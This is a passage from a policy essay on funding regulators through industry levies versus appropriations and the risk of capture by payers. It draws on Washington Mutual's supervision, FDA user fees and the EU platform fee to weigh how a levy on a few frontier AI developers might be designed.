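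The clause would have been weak even with a different director. Because the president can dismiss the director at will, a director who wanted to keep the job would hesitate to request a large budget for a bureau that the president wanted to close. Justice Alito had warned of such pressure in his dissent.

Income outside the budget therefore frees an overseer's head from both Congress and the president if that person is secure in office. If the president can dismiss the head at any time, this income mainly removes Congress's influence and leaves the president's in place.

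A levy has the same limitation when another agency controls the budget. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, gets its money from fees on those companies and on brokers. But the SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its budget every year. A president's appointees to the SEC can therefore shrink the board without a vote in Congress, and the companies that pay the fees have no reason to object to lower ones.

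| Overseer | Does it need a yearly vote in Congress? | Who can reduce its spending without a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Yes | Its own leaders, or Congress in the yearly budget |
| FDIC | No | Its own board |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | No | Its own board and the SEC |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | No | Its director |

In every row, the president's appointees, or people they appoint, can cut the overseer's spending. Independent funding takes that decision away from Congress but doesn't determine who makes it instead.

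Defenders of presidential control would reply that this is how democracy should work. Vought has called the bureau "woke & weaponized" against industries it disliked, and a president who campaigned against heavy regulation has some right to appoint people who will enforce the law differently. That is a reasonable argument for a smaller or more cautious bureau, but a weak one for closing it, because Congress created the bureau by law and had just chosen, in July 2025, to lower its funding limit and keep it in existence.

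After failing to close the bureau by refusing its money, Vought had to ask Congress to change the law. Shortly before leaving as acting director, he told a House panel that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form" and urged legislators to reduce its funding and authority further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. Mark Paoletta had replaced him by September 2026.

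## Do fees make overseers lenient toward the firms that pay?

A levy can keep an overseer running when politicians would rather cut its funding, but it also gives the overseer a reason to please the firms that pay it. Firms may have this influence simply because they can leave, even without a vote on the budget or seats on the board like those FINRA's members have. American banks can choose among several supervisors, and a bank that switches supervisors pays its fees to the new one instead.

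### What strictness can cost an overseer

A simple formula describes the risk an overseer takes with its budget when it is strict with one firm:

*Expected budget loss = the firm's share of the overseer's income × the added chance that the firm leaves*

The added chance is how much more likely the firm is to leave under strict supervision than under lenient supervision. Suppose a bank pays 12% of its supervisor's income and has a 5% chance of leaving this year if the supervisor is lenient and a 15% chance if the supervisor is strict. Strictness adds 10 percentage points to the chance of leaving, so it costs the supervisor an expected 1.2% of its income.

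| Payer (invented figures) | Share of income | Added chance of leaving | Expected loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank that can change supervisor | 12% | 10 points | 1.2% |
| Small bank that can change supervisor | 0.1% | 50 points | 0.05% |
| Only payer, with no other supervisor to choose | 100% | 0 points | 0% |

An overseer risks losing the most income by being strict with a firm that pays a lot and could easily leave. Strictness is much more likely to drive away a small bank than a sole payer with nowhere else to go, but the supervisor would hardly notice the loss of the small bank's fees. The sole payer supplies the whole budget, but strictness puts none of it at risk because that firm can't leave.

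Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were in a similar position to the only payer in the table. They couldn't legally switch to another supervisor, so OFHEO couldn't lose their fees by being strict. Fannie Mae instead put pressure on OFHEO through Congress, which the formula doesn't include.

The formula also simplifies the loss of fees when a firm leaves. The overseer saves some money because it no longer has to inspect the firm. But the firm may stay away for years, and if the overseer raises its rates to replace the lost fees, other firms have a reason to leave too.

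Fees can also give a supervisor a reason to be strict. A bank that fails stops paying, so a supervisor that cared only about its income over several decades would try hard to prevent failures. But the head of an agency may not look that far ahead, because a risky bank can be profitable for years and collapse after the head has retired.

### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Critics of levies often cite Washington Mutual (WaMu), a failed thrift with more than $300 billion in assets. Thrifts are savings banks that lend mainly for housing. WaMu's main supervisor, the federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), got most of its funding from assessments on the thrifts it supervised.

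WaMu supplied 12 to 15% of that assessment income from 2003 to 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). John Reich, who directed the OTS from 2005 to 2009, told a Senate subcommittee that the share was about 12 to 13% (*Statement of John M. Reich*, 2010). The OTS collected $267.3 million in assessments in 2008, so WaMu's share would have been roughly $32 million to $40 million a year.

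The OTS would have saved little by losing WaMu. OTS staff spent about 63,000 hours on the two examinations from January 2007 to September 2008, which is the work of around 20 of the agency's roughly 1,000 employees. Even allowing for managers and overheads, WaMu seems to have paid far more than its supervision cost, and the surplus helped to pay for the rest of the agency.

The second term in the formula, the added chance of leaving, is harder to estimate. Large lenders did change supervisors. Countrywide, one of WaMu's main competitors, moved to the OTS in 2007 after its previous supervisors had looked more closely at its property appraisals and criticised one of its main types of mortgage, according to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013). WaMu could in principle have left the OTS, but the inspectors general's summary contains no sign that it threatened to.

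In 2005 WaMu's managers shifted the bank from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans. The next year they estimated that subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit records, had more than ten times the profit margin of government-backed loans. WaMu also let many borrowers state their income without proving it, including about 90% of those who took out home equity loans.

The Office of Thrift Supervision inspected Washington Mutual thoroughly. Its examiners recorded 545 findings from 2003 to 2008 and spent more hours on the bank as the risks grew. But the number they classed as criticisms, the most serious category, fell from 25 in 2003 to 3 in 2006 and 1 in 2007. They kept giving the bank the second-best of five overall ratings, which means "fundamentally sound".

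The FDIC, which insured WaMu's deposits, kept its own risk rating of the bank. Rymer, then the FDIC's inspector general, compared it with the primary regulator's rating in *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010).

| Date | OTS rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) | FDIC risk rating (A is lowest risk, E is highest) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | 2 | B |
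| July 2004 | 2 | B/C |
| June 2007 | 2 | C |
| March 2008 | 3 | D |
| June 2008 | 3 | E |

The OTS took no enforcement action over WaMu's safety until 2008, when the bank was already losing money. In March it obtained a board resolution that dealt only with the bank's immediate need for cash. In September it obtained a signed promise to fix the problems its examiners had found. Both measures were informal. The OTS closed the bank on September 25, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase without a loss to the insurance fund.

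### Did the fees matter?

Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate inquiry, asked why the OTS had been so reluctant to act. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) quotes a 2007 email in which Reich told his staff that WaMu's chief executive wanted to have lunch and added, "He's my largest constituent." Levin thought the email showed that the OTS had forgotten whom it worked for.

Levin suggested only that the fees "may be" part of the explanation. He also quoted a 2005 email from the examiner in charge of WaMu, who found it hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" the bank because it had not yet suffered real losses. Under the OTS's own handbook, examiners didn't have to wait for losses. The email suggests that the examiners could see the risks but found it difficult to insist on change while the bank was profitable, which could explain their leniency without any influence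 from fees.

The inspectors general concluded that the OTS should have lowered WaMu's rating and taken formal action sooner. They also criticised the agency for relying on the bank's own system to track whether the bank had fixed its problems. They don't mention the fees in their summary of these failings.

Reich told the subcommittee that he had "never ever felt beholden" to WaMu because of the income it provided to the OTS, and that the suggestion insulted thousands of career examiners. He said his greatest regret was not stopping loans made without proof of borrowers' income. He had accepted the argument that West Coast lenders had made such loans for more than 20 years with very small losses. He blamed WaMu's failure on a run by depositors, who withdrew $16.4 billion in ten days.

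Reich had an obvious interest in denying it, and people are often poor judges of their own motives. His better argument was that reviews of failed banks had found the same pattern at all the federal bank supervisors: examiners identified serious weaknesses that the bank then failed to correct. Two of those supervisors, the Fed and the FDIC, don't charge banks for examinations, so fees can't explain the pattern there.

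The FDIC's record on WaMu supports both sides. The FDIC didn't depend on WaMu's money, since the bank paid no deposit insurance premiums from 2003 to 2007, and it stood to lose a great deal if the bank failed. Its ratings reflected concern almost four years before the OTS's did. The OTS then obstructed the FDIC. According to Levin, the OTS delayed giving an FDIC examiner space at the bank and rejected his requests to look at its loan files.

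Yet the two ratings measured slightly different things. The FDIC's covered future risks, while examiners in practice used the OTS's scale to describe a bank's present condition. The FDIC could also challenge the OTS's rating and take enforcement action itself. It didn't challenge the rating until 2008, and it never used its enforcement powers against WaMu because the procedure was too cumbersome. So the FDIC also failed to stop the bank, even though it had no fees at stake.

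The OTS's treatment of smaller thrifts also weakens the case against the fees. If the fee formula encouraged leniency, the OTS would have been most lenient with its largest payer, WaMu. But after reviewing other thrifts that failed in the crisis, the Treasury's inspector general had already recommended that the OTS take formal action sooner and make sure that high ratings were properly supported, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. If the OTS was slow to act against thrifts that paid much less, something besides WaMu's share of its income contributed to the delays. These reviews cover only thrifts that failed, however, so they can't show how the OTS treated large and small payers in general.

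WaMu's fees probably gave the OTS some reason to be lenient, and the OTS was lenient. But this case alone can't show that the fees caused the leniency, because nobody can observe how the OTS would have treated WaMu if it had paid no fees.

### Examiners who take turns at the same banks

Comparing many banks raises a different problem, because banks choose their supervisors and a lenient one may attract banks that were already risky. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying American banks with state charters, which have two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Fed or the FDIC.

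A 1994 law led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining each bank, with 12 months between examinations, or 18 if the bank is small. Because the turns follow a set schedule, a bank in trouble can't arrange for the more lenient examiner to come. If federal examiners keep giving the same banks worse ratings than state examiners do, the difference must come from the examiners.

The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks that had one of the two best ratings at their previous examination, since only those banks were in the rotation. Federal examiners were stricter. They made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to one of the three worst ratings, but only 45% of the upgrades. If the two kinds of examiner had been equally strict, each figure would have been about 50%.

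When a federal examiner replaced a state one, a bank's rating worsened on average by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the bank's rating usually varied over time. The gap was largest for the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. The true difference may be greater, because some banks began tidying up their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived.

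There is some evidence that the state examiners were too lenient, though a stricter rating isn't necessarily more accurate. A bank was 40% more likely to end up with one of the two worst ratings when the gap between its past federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures, but Agarwal and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that lenient examiners caused them. They found no sign that federal strictness reduced lending growth.

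### Fees, local ties or skill?

The state departments charge the banks for supervision, and the federal agencies don't charge them for examinations. Fees could therefore explain the state departments' greater leniency, but so could other differences between state and federal supervisors. State officials may worry more about local jobs, and state departments may have less skilled staff.

To separate these explanations, the study examined which factors widened the gap between federal and state ratings. The table shows the effect on the gap of a one-standard-deviation change in each factor.

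| Change | Approximate increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | 50% |
| Larger bank | 30% |
| State examiners less likely to move to jobs in finance | 25% |
| Slower growth in local house prices | 20% |
| Less spending on training state examiners | 10% |

The unemployment and house price data suggest that state examiners are more lenient with banks when the local economy is weak. The results for training and jobs suggest that less skilled examiners are more lenient, assuming private firms hire the better ones. States whose examiners moved into finance most often were stricter, which is evidence against the idea that examiners are lenient because they hope for a job at a bank.

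Only the result for bank size relates to fees. Agarwal and colleagues didn't know what each bank paid in fees, so they used its size, because state fees rise with a bank's assets. State examiners were more lenient with larger banks, as we would expect if fees caused leniency. But a large bank also employs more local people and is harder to understand, so the result fits the other two explanations equally well.

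A bank's size also affects both parts of the formula. A larger bank pays more in fees, and it can leave more easily because the costs of changing charter or moving to another state are largely fixed and so matter less to it. Even if regulators were lenient toward large banks because they feared losing fees, the study couldn't show whether the banks' share of a regulator's income or their chance of leaving mattered more.

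Fees probably don't explain most of the average gap. The banks in the study were small, with average assets at the start of the period of $95 million in the FDIC's group and $160 million in the Fed's. Unless a state had very few banks, losing one of that size would have cost its banking department little. So the formula predicts only slight leniency toward a typical bank in the sample, but the gap was large.

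The study also found that state examiners tended to be more lenient where the legislature had a role in controlling their department's budget, which might mean that banks were lobbying legislators. This result disappeared once the study accounted for other differences between the states, so it is weak evidence.

To isolate the effect of fees, a researcher would need similar banks that had the same supervisor but paid different amounts for reasons unrelated to their risk. The rotation of examiners can't isolate this effect, because the examiners' skills and loyalties change at the same time as the source of money. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014), a working paper, addresses the link between funding and incentives in banking.

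### Drug companies that pay for their reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) lets it charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid $4.3 million for an application that required clinical data, and the yearly programme fee was just over $400,000, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in health product regulation. About half of the FDA's total budget comes from fee programmes, including PDUFA.

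A drug company is much less able than a bank to leave its regulator. A company that dislikes the FDA can't choose another American drug regulator, and few companies would give up the American market to avoid a strict review. The application fee also pays for the review itself, so the FDA keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. By the formula, being strict with one company should cost the FDA very little.

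A single company's departure would hardly affect the FDA, but the industry as a whole has more leverage, because the law that allows the fees lasts only five years at a time. The current version expires on September 30, 2027. If Congress doesn't renew it, the FDA loses its power to collect any of the fees, which pay for "a substantial share" of drug reviews, according to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies.

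Drug companies would also suffer if the fees ended, since an FDA with fewer reviewers would take longer to approve their drugs. This limits how much pressure they can put on the agency. An industry that wanted less oversight, and didn't need its overseer's approval to sell its products, would have less reason to keep the fees going.

Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates a "commitment letter" with the industry that sets out what the agency will do with the money. American Action Forum, a think tank, says the letter includes performance goals for how quickly the FDA reviews drugs. The public can comment before and after the negotiations, but the companies' representatives take part in them.

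The latest round took 127 negotiating sessions (Orelli, *BIO 2026*, 2026). At one meeting in January, nine officials and seven industry representatives, including people from Eli Lilly and Bayer, met to go over the programme's finances and answer the industry's questions about an adjustment the FDA had proposed (FDA minutes, 2026). The FDA released the proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 in August, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), but Congress still has to pass a law to continue the fees.

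The companies used the negotiations partly to check how the FDA was spending their money. In February they asked why its payroll spending under the programme had risen in fiscal year 2025 even though it had cut staff, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026). That is a reasonable question for a payer, and a legislature might ask it too. But raising such questions in negotiations gives the drug companies a much larger role in the FDA's budget than British banks have in the Bank of England's.

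The companies also won at least one concession. The negotiators had discussed a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on people outside the United States. By April this had become a $2 million discount for companies that run those first trials in the United States, according to BioCentury (2026), although the agreement was not yet final. This is good evidence that the companies can influence what they pay, but the dispute was about where they run their trials, so it isn't evidence that the FDA asks for less proof that a drug is safe.

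Legislators could use fees as an excuse to cut public funding. Congress has guarded against this by letting the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set minimum, a rule American Action Forum calls a "trigger". The rule keeps taxpayers paying for part of the work, but it also means the FDA would lose its fees if Congress cut funding below that minimum.

### The effect of money and the effect of deadlines

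BIO credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", in which American patients waited longer than patients elsewhere for new medicines. BIO represents companies that gain from quick approvals, and much else has changed since 1992, so its account needs some caution. But the fees plausibly sped up reviews, since they paid for staff the FDA would not otherwise have had.

An agency with more reviewers can approve drugs faster and still check everything, so faster approval isn't necessarily leniency. Speed also matters because patients can die waiting for a good drug, as well as from a bad one that the FDA should have rejected. But the FDA may have gained some of its speed by checking less, either because it depended on the companies' money or because it had promised to meet a deadline.

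These two causes should produce different patterns. If deadlines push reviewers to approve drugs before they have finished checking them, safety problems should be more common among drugs approved just before a deadline than among similar drugs approved earlier, whatever share of the fees their makers pay. If the cause is dependence on particular payers, companies that pay more should get easier decisions on similar drugs than companies that pay less, even when no deadline is near.

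Evidence of a deadline effect would therefore not show that fees make overseers lenient. Congress could impose the same deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency, and its reviewers would be just as rushed. An agency could also charge fees without promising the payers anything about speed.

At the FDA, though, the effects of the deadlines and the money are hard to separate completely. Companies help set the review goals in the same negotiations that decide the fees, and the FDA needs a new law every five years to keep collecting them. If it often missed its goals, it would be in a weaker position at the next renewal. The fees may therefore add to the pressure to meet deadlines, even if no reviewer thinks about what a particular company pays.

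More money can also relieve deadline pressure, because a larger staff can complete a full review in the time allowed. The danger of a rushed review is greatest when the overseer has agreed to a short deadline and then loses staff. An AI overseer with a fixed number of days to test a system before its release would face that danger even if taxpayers funded it entirely.

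## What changes when the payers are a few AI developers

Governments still spend very little on overseeing AI developers, and most of the money comes from ordinary public budgets. New York will begin charging large developers for oversight in 2027, and the European Union already charges large online platforms. A levy on AI developers would differ from one on banks or brokers mainly because far fewer firms would pay it. About 3,200 firms pay FINRA's fees, but a levy on the most advanced AI developers might have only six payers.

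### Testing bodies that live on public money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government, including for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI can't fine a developer or block a release, so it isn't yet an overseer, but one of the bills now before Congress would give it some oversight powers.

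Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026. The statement that accompanied the law told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Because the CAISI figure is only a maximum, NIST could give CAISI less than $10 million without disobeying Congress.

The administration wants CAISI to grow. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11.0 million and the 2027 request at $28.0 million. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version of the budget would give them slightly less than that. CAISI therefore depends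 on a yearly vote and on its parent agency's willingness to shrink other work.

Even $28 million is a small sum for this job. Assuming an evaluator costs $350,000 a year including overheads, $11 million pays for about 31 people and $28 million for 80, with nothing left for computing. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money after authorising it.

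Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests leading models before their release. It began as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 a minister said it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Being close to the prime minister may help the institute get funding while the prime minister cares about AI risks, but may hurt it under a successor who doesn't.

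Developers have started to support some of the institute's work. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. With contributions from Microsoft and others, the total is now more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI thus supplies about a fifth of the funding for a flagship project at the institute, which also tests OpenAI's models.

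A gift for research seems less worrying than a fee for testing, because it doesn't pay the testers' salaries. But a donor can stop giving at any time. If the institute came to rely on such gifts for its core work, it would depend on its donors as it would on firms paying a levy, but the donors would have no legal duty to pay.

In the EU, the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. The office is part of the European Commission and gets most of its funding from the EU budget, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on every year.

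### New York's charge on large developers

New York has chosen a levy to fund AI oversight. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

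Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the law. A developer is large if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

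The clause is mandatory and covers both direct and indirect costs, so the office shouldn't need a subsidy from taxpayers. But "pro rata" only means "in proportion", and the clause doesn't specify in proportion to what. The department could divide the costs according to revenue, computing power or the number of users in New York, and each choice would favour different companies.

The clause also does not specify how much the office may spend. If state legislators keep control of the total, the office could end up like OFHEO, where the firms paid but politicians held the budget down. For now the cost should be modest, because most of the office's listed duties are to collect and review documents. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

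A developer could avoid the charge by keeping its most advanced models out of New York, but few would give up that market to save a small fee. The office should therefore put little of its income at risk by being strict with one developer. Persuading Congress to override state laws on AI would cost developers less than leaving New York. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such a federal law could end New York's levy along with the duties it pays for.

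### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. The comparison covers powers and testing but not funding. A new office in the Commerce Department would normally need a yearly appropriation, unless Congress wrote a levy or another permanent source into the law.

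The SAFE AI Act would need the largest public payroll, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. An agency with CAISI's present budget would struggle to enforce such a limit against even one large developer.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations, so the government would need fewer evaluators of its own. That would lower the public cost but move the funding problem to the testers. If developers choose and pay the organisations, an organisation that wants more work has a reason to please the developers.

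The bills also differ in how much reason they would give developers to defend the regulator's budget. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so an understaffed regulator would delay its products. Drug companies want a well-staffed FDA for the same reason. If developers can release a model unless the regulator stops them, a staff shortage benefits them, and they have less reason to defend the budget. An approval requirement could protect the regulator's funding better than a power to block releases, though it would also make developers press for quick approvals.

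### Auditors that developers hire themselves

Developers have already agreed to one form of outside checking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they accepted deadlines for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026) lists the deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

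Each company can choose its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit. The formula from the discussion of bank supervisors shows the risk. Suppose an audit firm earns 20% of its income from one developer, and a harsh report makes that developer 50 percentage points more likely to hire someone else next year. The report would then cost the firm an expected 10% of its income, compared with 1.2% for the supervisor that was strict with a large bank in the earlier example. Both sets of figures are invented, but an audit client can usually change auditors much more easily than a bank can change its charter.

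The accord does little to limit this risk. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. It could also agree a narrow scope that left out the main dangers, then publish a favourable report that customers might mistake for a wider endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. But her objection is sound, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

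An auditor of this kind also lacks an overseer's authority. It can report a problem to the developer but can't make it delay a release. If the developer ignores the report, its board or a government with the power to act has to step in.

### The European fee on large platforms

The closest existing model for an AI levy is probably the fee that the European Commission charges under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission supervises platforms and search engines with very large numbers of users in the EU. Each year it estimates the cost of this supervision and divides it among the companies, roughly in proportion to each service's average monthly users. Article 43 of the Act caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

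As with an AI levy, the payers are few and include some of the world's richest companies. In November 2023 the European Commission set the first fees for TikTok and for Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Meta and TikTok soon sued, and on September 10, 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the fee decisions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

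The dispute was about how to count users. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures that the Act already requires platforms to report. The Commission had instead relied on estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It explained that the platforms counted users in different ways and that some wanted their figures kept confidential.

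In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted much of the Commission's reasoning. It held that a fee proportional to user numbers depends on each service's size relative to the others, so the Commission had good reason to measure them all in the same way. The rules also let the Commission use "any other information available", and it didn't have to prefer the platforms' own numbers.

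The Commission lost because it put its counting method in the separate decisions setting each company's fee. Under the Act, the detailed method for setting fees belongs in a delegated act, a set of general rules that supplements the law. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the governments can object before it takes effect. The General Court held that using the individual decisions instead avoided the required scrutiny of an essential part of the calculation.

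The platforms still had to pay. The judges found no error in the obligation itself, so they kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. This gave the Commission time to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. If the judges had found that the companies owed nothing, the Commission might have had to return the money and find another way to cover its costs.

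The court did not base the annulment on TikTok's other arguments, which included challenges to how the Commission applied the profit limit and estimated its costs. It therefore did not endorse a profit-based limit as a way to share those costs.

An AI levy could face the same measurement problem. Developers may count users, revenue or computing power in different ways and treat the figures as trade secrets. New York does not explain what it means by "pro rata", so the department must later settle the most disputed part of the calculation, and a developer could challenge its choice. A legislature could reduce this risk by specifying in the law which quantity to measure and what information an overseer may use to measure it.

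### Why a limit based on profit fails for AI

A developer can have billions of dollars in revenue but no profit, because it spends even more on chips, data centres and staff. The table applies the EU's limit of 0.05% to three invented companies.

| Invented developer | Revenue | Profit or loss | Most it could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable AI company | $50 billion | $10 billion profit | $5 million |
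| AI company that is still investing heavily | $50 billion | $5 billion loss | $0 |
| Technology group with other businesses | $400 billion | $100 billion profit | $50 million |

The first two companies have the same revenue and may need the same amount of inspection, but only one pays. The loss-making company may need more inspection, since investor pressure could lead it to release models early.

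The limit also leaves a shortfall that someone has to cover. Suppose inspecting the first two companies costs $8 million, so an equal split would charge each $4 million. Under the limit, the second company pays nothing. Even if the overseer moves the whole bill to the first company, which is profitable, it can collect only $5 million. The first company then pays $1 million more than its equal share, and the overseer is still $3 million short.

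The limit is reasonable for online platforms. Wikipedia has an enormous audience but no shareholders, and a fee based only on its users could be a heavy burden. But this protection is of little use in a levy on developers that spend billions on computing. A revenue threshold like New York's already exempts small developers, and large ones still pay even if they lose money.

A limit of 0.05% of profits is also too low to fund a big overseer. The paying companies would need combined annual profits of $1 trillion for the levy to raise $500 million a year. A higher percentage would reduce the profits needed, but a company that made a loss would still pay nothing.

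### A $500 million levy on six developers

Suppose Congress creates an AI overseer with $500 million a year, about 45 times CAISI's current budget. At $350,000 per person, the overseer could pay for more than 1,400 staff, or for several hundred staff and a lot of computing.

The developers could afford the levy. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion of annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. The levy would take 0.5% of that revenue if the two companies paid all of it, and less if others shared the cost. FINRA's members pay about 0.2% of their revenue.

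The harder problem is payer concentration, the share of an overseer's income that comes from its largest payers. If six developers split the bill equally, each pays $83.3 million and supplies 16.7% of the budget, slightly more than the 12 to 15% of assessment income that Washington Mutual supplied to its supervisor. An unequal split would make the largest share even bigger. Even with equal shares, the overseer would need at least nine payers to bring each below 12%.

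Charging by revenue makes the concentration worse. The six developers in this table are invented.

| Developer | Revenue, $ billion | Equal split, $ million | Split by revenue, $ million | Share of budget if split by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 83.3 | 166.7 | 33.3% |
| B | 50 | 83.3 | 166.7 | 33.3% |
| C | 20 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 13.3% |
| D | 15 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 10.0% |
| E | 10 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 6.7% |
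| F | 5 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 3.3% |

An equal split takes 1.7% of developer F's revenue but only 0.17% of developer A's, which is hard to defend as fair. A split by revenue takes 0.33% of each developer's revenue, but A and B then supply two-thirds of the budget. Splitting by revenue seems preferable if the law gives the payers no control over the total, since concentrated funding does the most damage when a large payer can withhold its money.

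Paying a large share of the budget also gives a developer less leverage over the oversight body if the developer must pay for as long as it sells AI in the United States. If only companies based in one state or country had to pay, a developer with a large share could pressure the oversight body by threatening to move.

A payer can also disappear without any threat. If one of six equal payers fails or merges with another, an overseer that charges fixed amounts loses $83.3 million, enough to employ about 240 staff at the assumed cost. If the overseer instead divides its budget among the remaining five, each pays $100 million. They would have good reason to complain about a 20% increase that their conduct did not cause.

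Six companies can also act together more easily than 3,200. A one-fifth cut in the levy would save each of six equal payers $16.7 million a year, enough to fund a lot of lobbying. If 3,200 firms shared the levy equally, the same cut would save each about $31,000 a year, and most would leave the lobbying to someone else.

But the developers would probably care much more about the overseer's decisions than about the levy. A developer with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in more than $4 billion a month, so even a short delay to an important release could cost it more than the levy. It might therefore lobby to cut the overseer's budget so that the overseer finds fewer problems, much as Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to use OFHEO's budget against its director.

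The developers are also rivals, which limits how well they can act together. If the overseer delayed one developer's model but let a rival's similar one through, the first developer would have the money and expertise to protest. Rivalry protects the overseer less when all the developers want the same thing, such as a weaker testing requirement for the whole industry. An AI overseer may therefore be most vulnerable to pressure over its general rules and total budget, which affect every payer in the same way.

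### Substitutes for a central bank's income

An AI overseer can't collect seigniorage, but several other sources might give it income outside the yearly budget. The table shows roughly what it would take for each source to raise $500 million a year. A legislature could end any of them with a new law, so the last column lists other ways the income could fall.

| Source | What would raise $500 million a year | What could reduce it without a new law |
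|---|---|---|
| Charge on computing power | 0.5% of $100 billion of spending on computing | Developers that use less computing or move it abroad |
| Endowment | $12.5 billion invested at 4% | Low returns, or overspending by its managers |
| Public shareholdings | $25 billion of shares that pay a 2% dividend | Company boards that cut the dividend |
| Central bank transfer | About 0.8% of the Fed's estimated yearly income from banknotes | An overseer's head who doesn't ask for it |

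#### Charging for computing power

A charge on computing would reach unprofitable developers that a profit-based fee misses, because they still have to buy computing. Governments also have some experience defining how to measure computing. The RAISE Act counts the operations in a model's original training and in any later fine-tuning, which makes it harder for developers to stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

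A charge on training alone might not raise much. With chips that each actually perform 400 trillion operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the New York threshold, would need about 69 million hours of chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million, and a 1% charge would bring in $1.4 million. The overseer would need about 360 such runs a year to collect $500 million. In practice, it would have to charge for much larger runs, or also for the computing that developers use to serve their customers.

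The base could also shrink while the danger grew. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and the charge would give them another small reason to do so. The overseer might have to raise its rate often. It would also have to rely on companies' own records of how much computing they used, which could lead to disputes like the one over TikTok's users.

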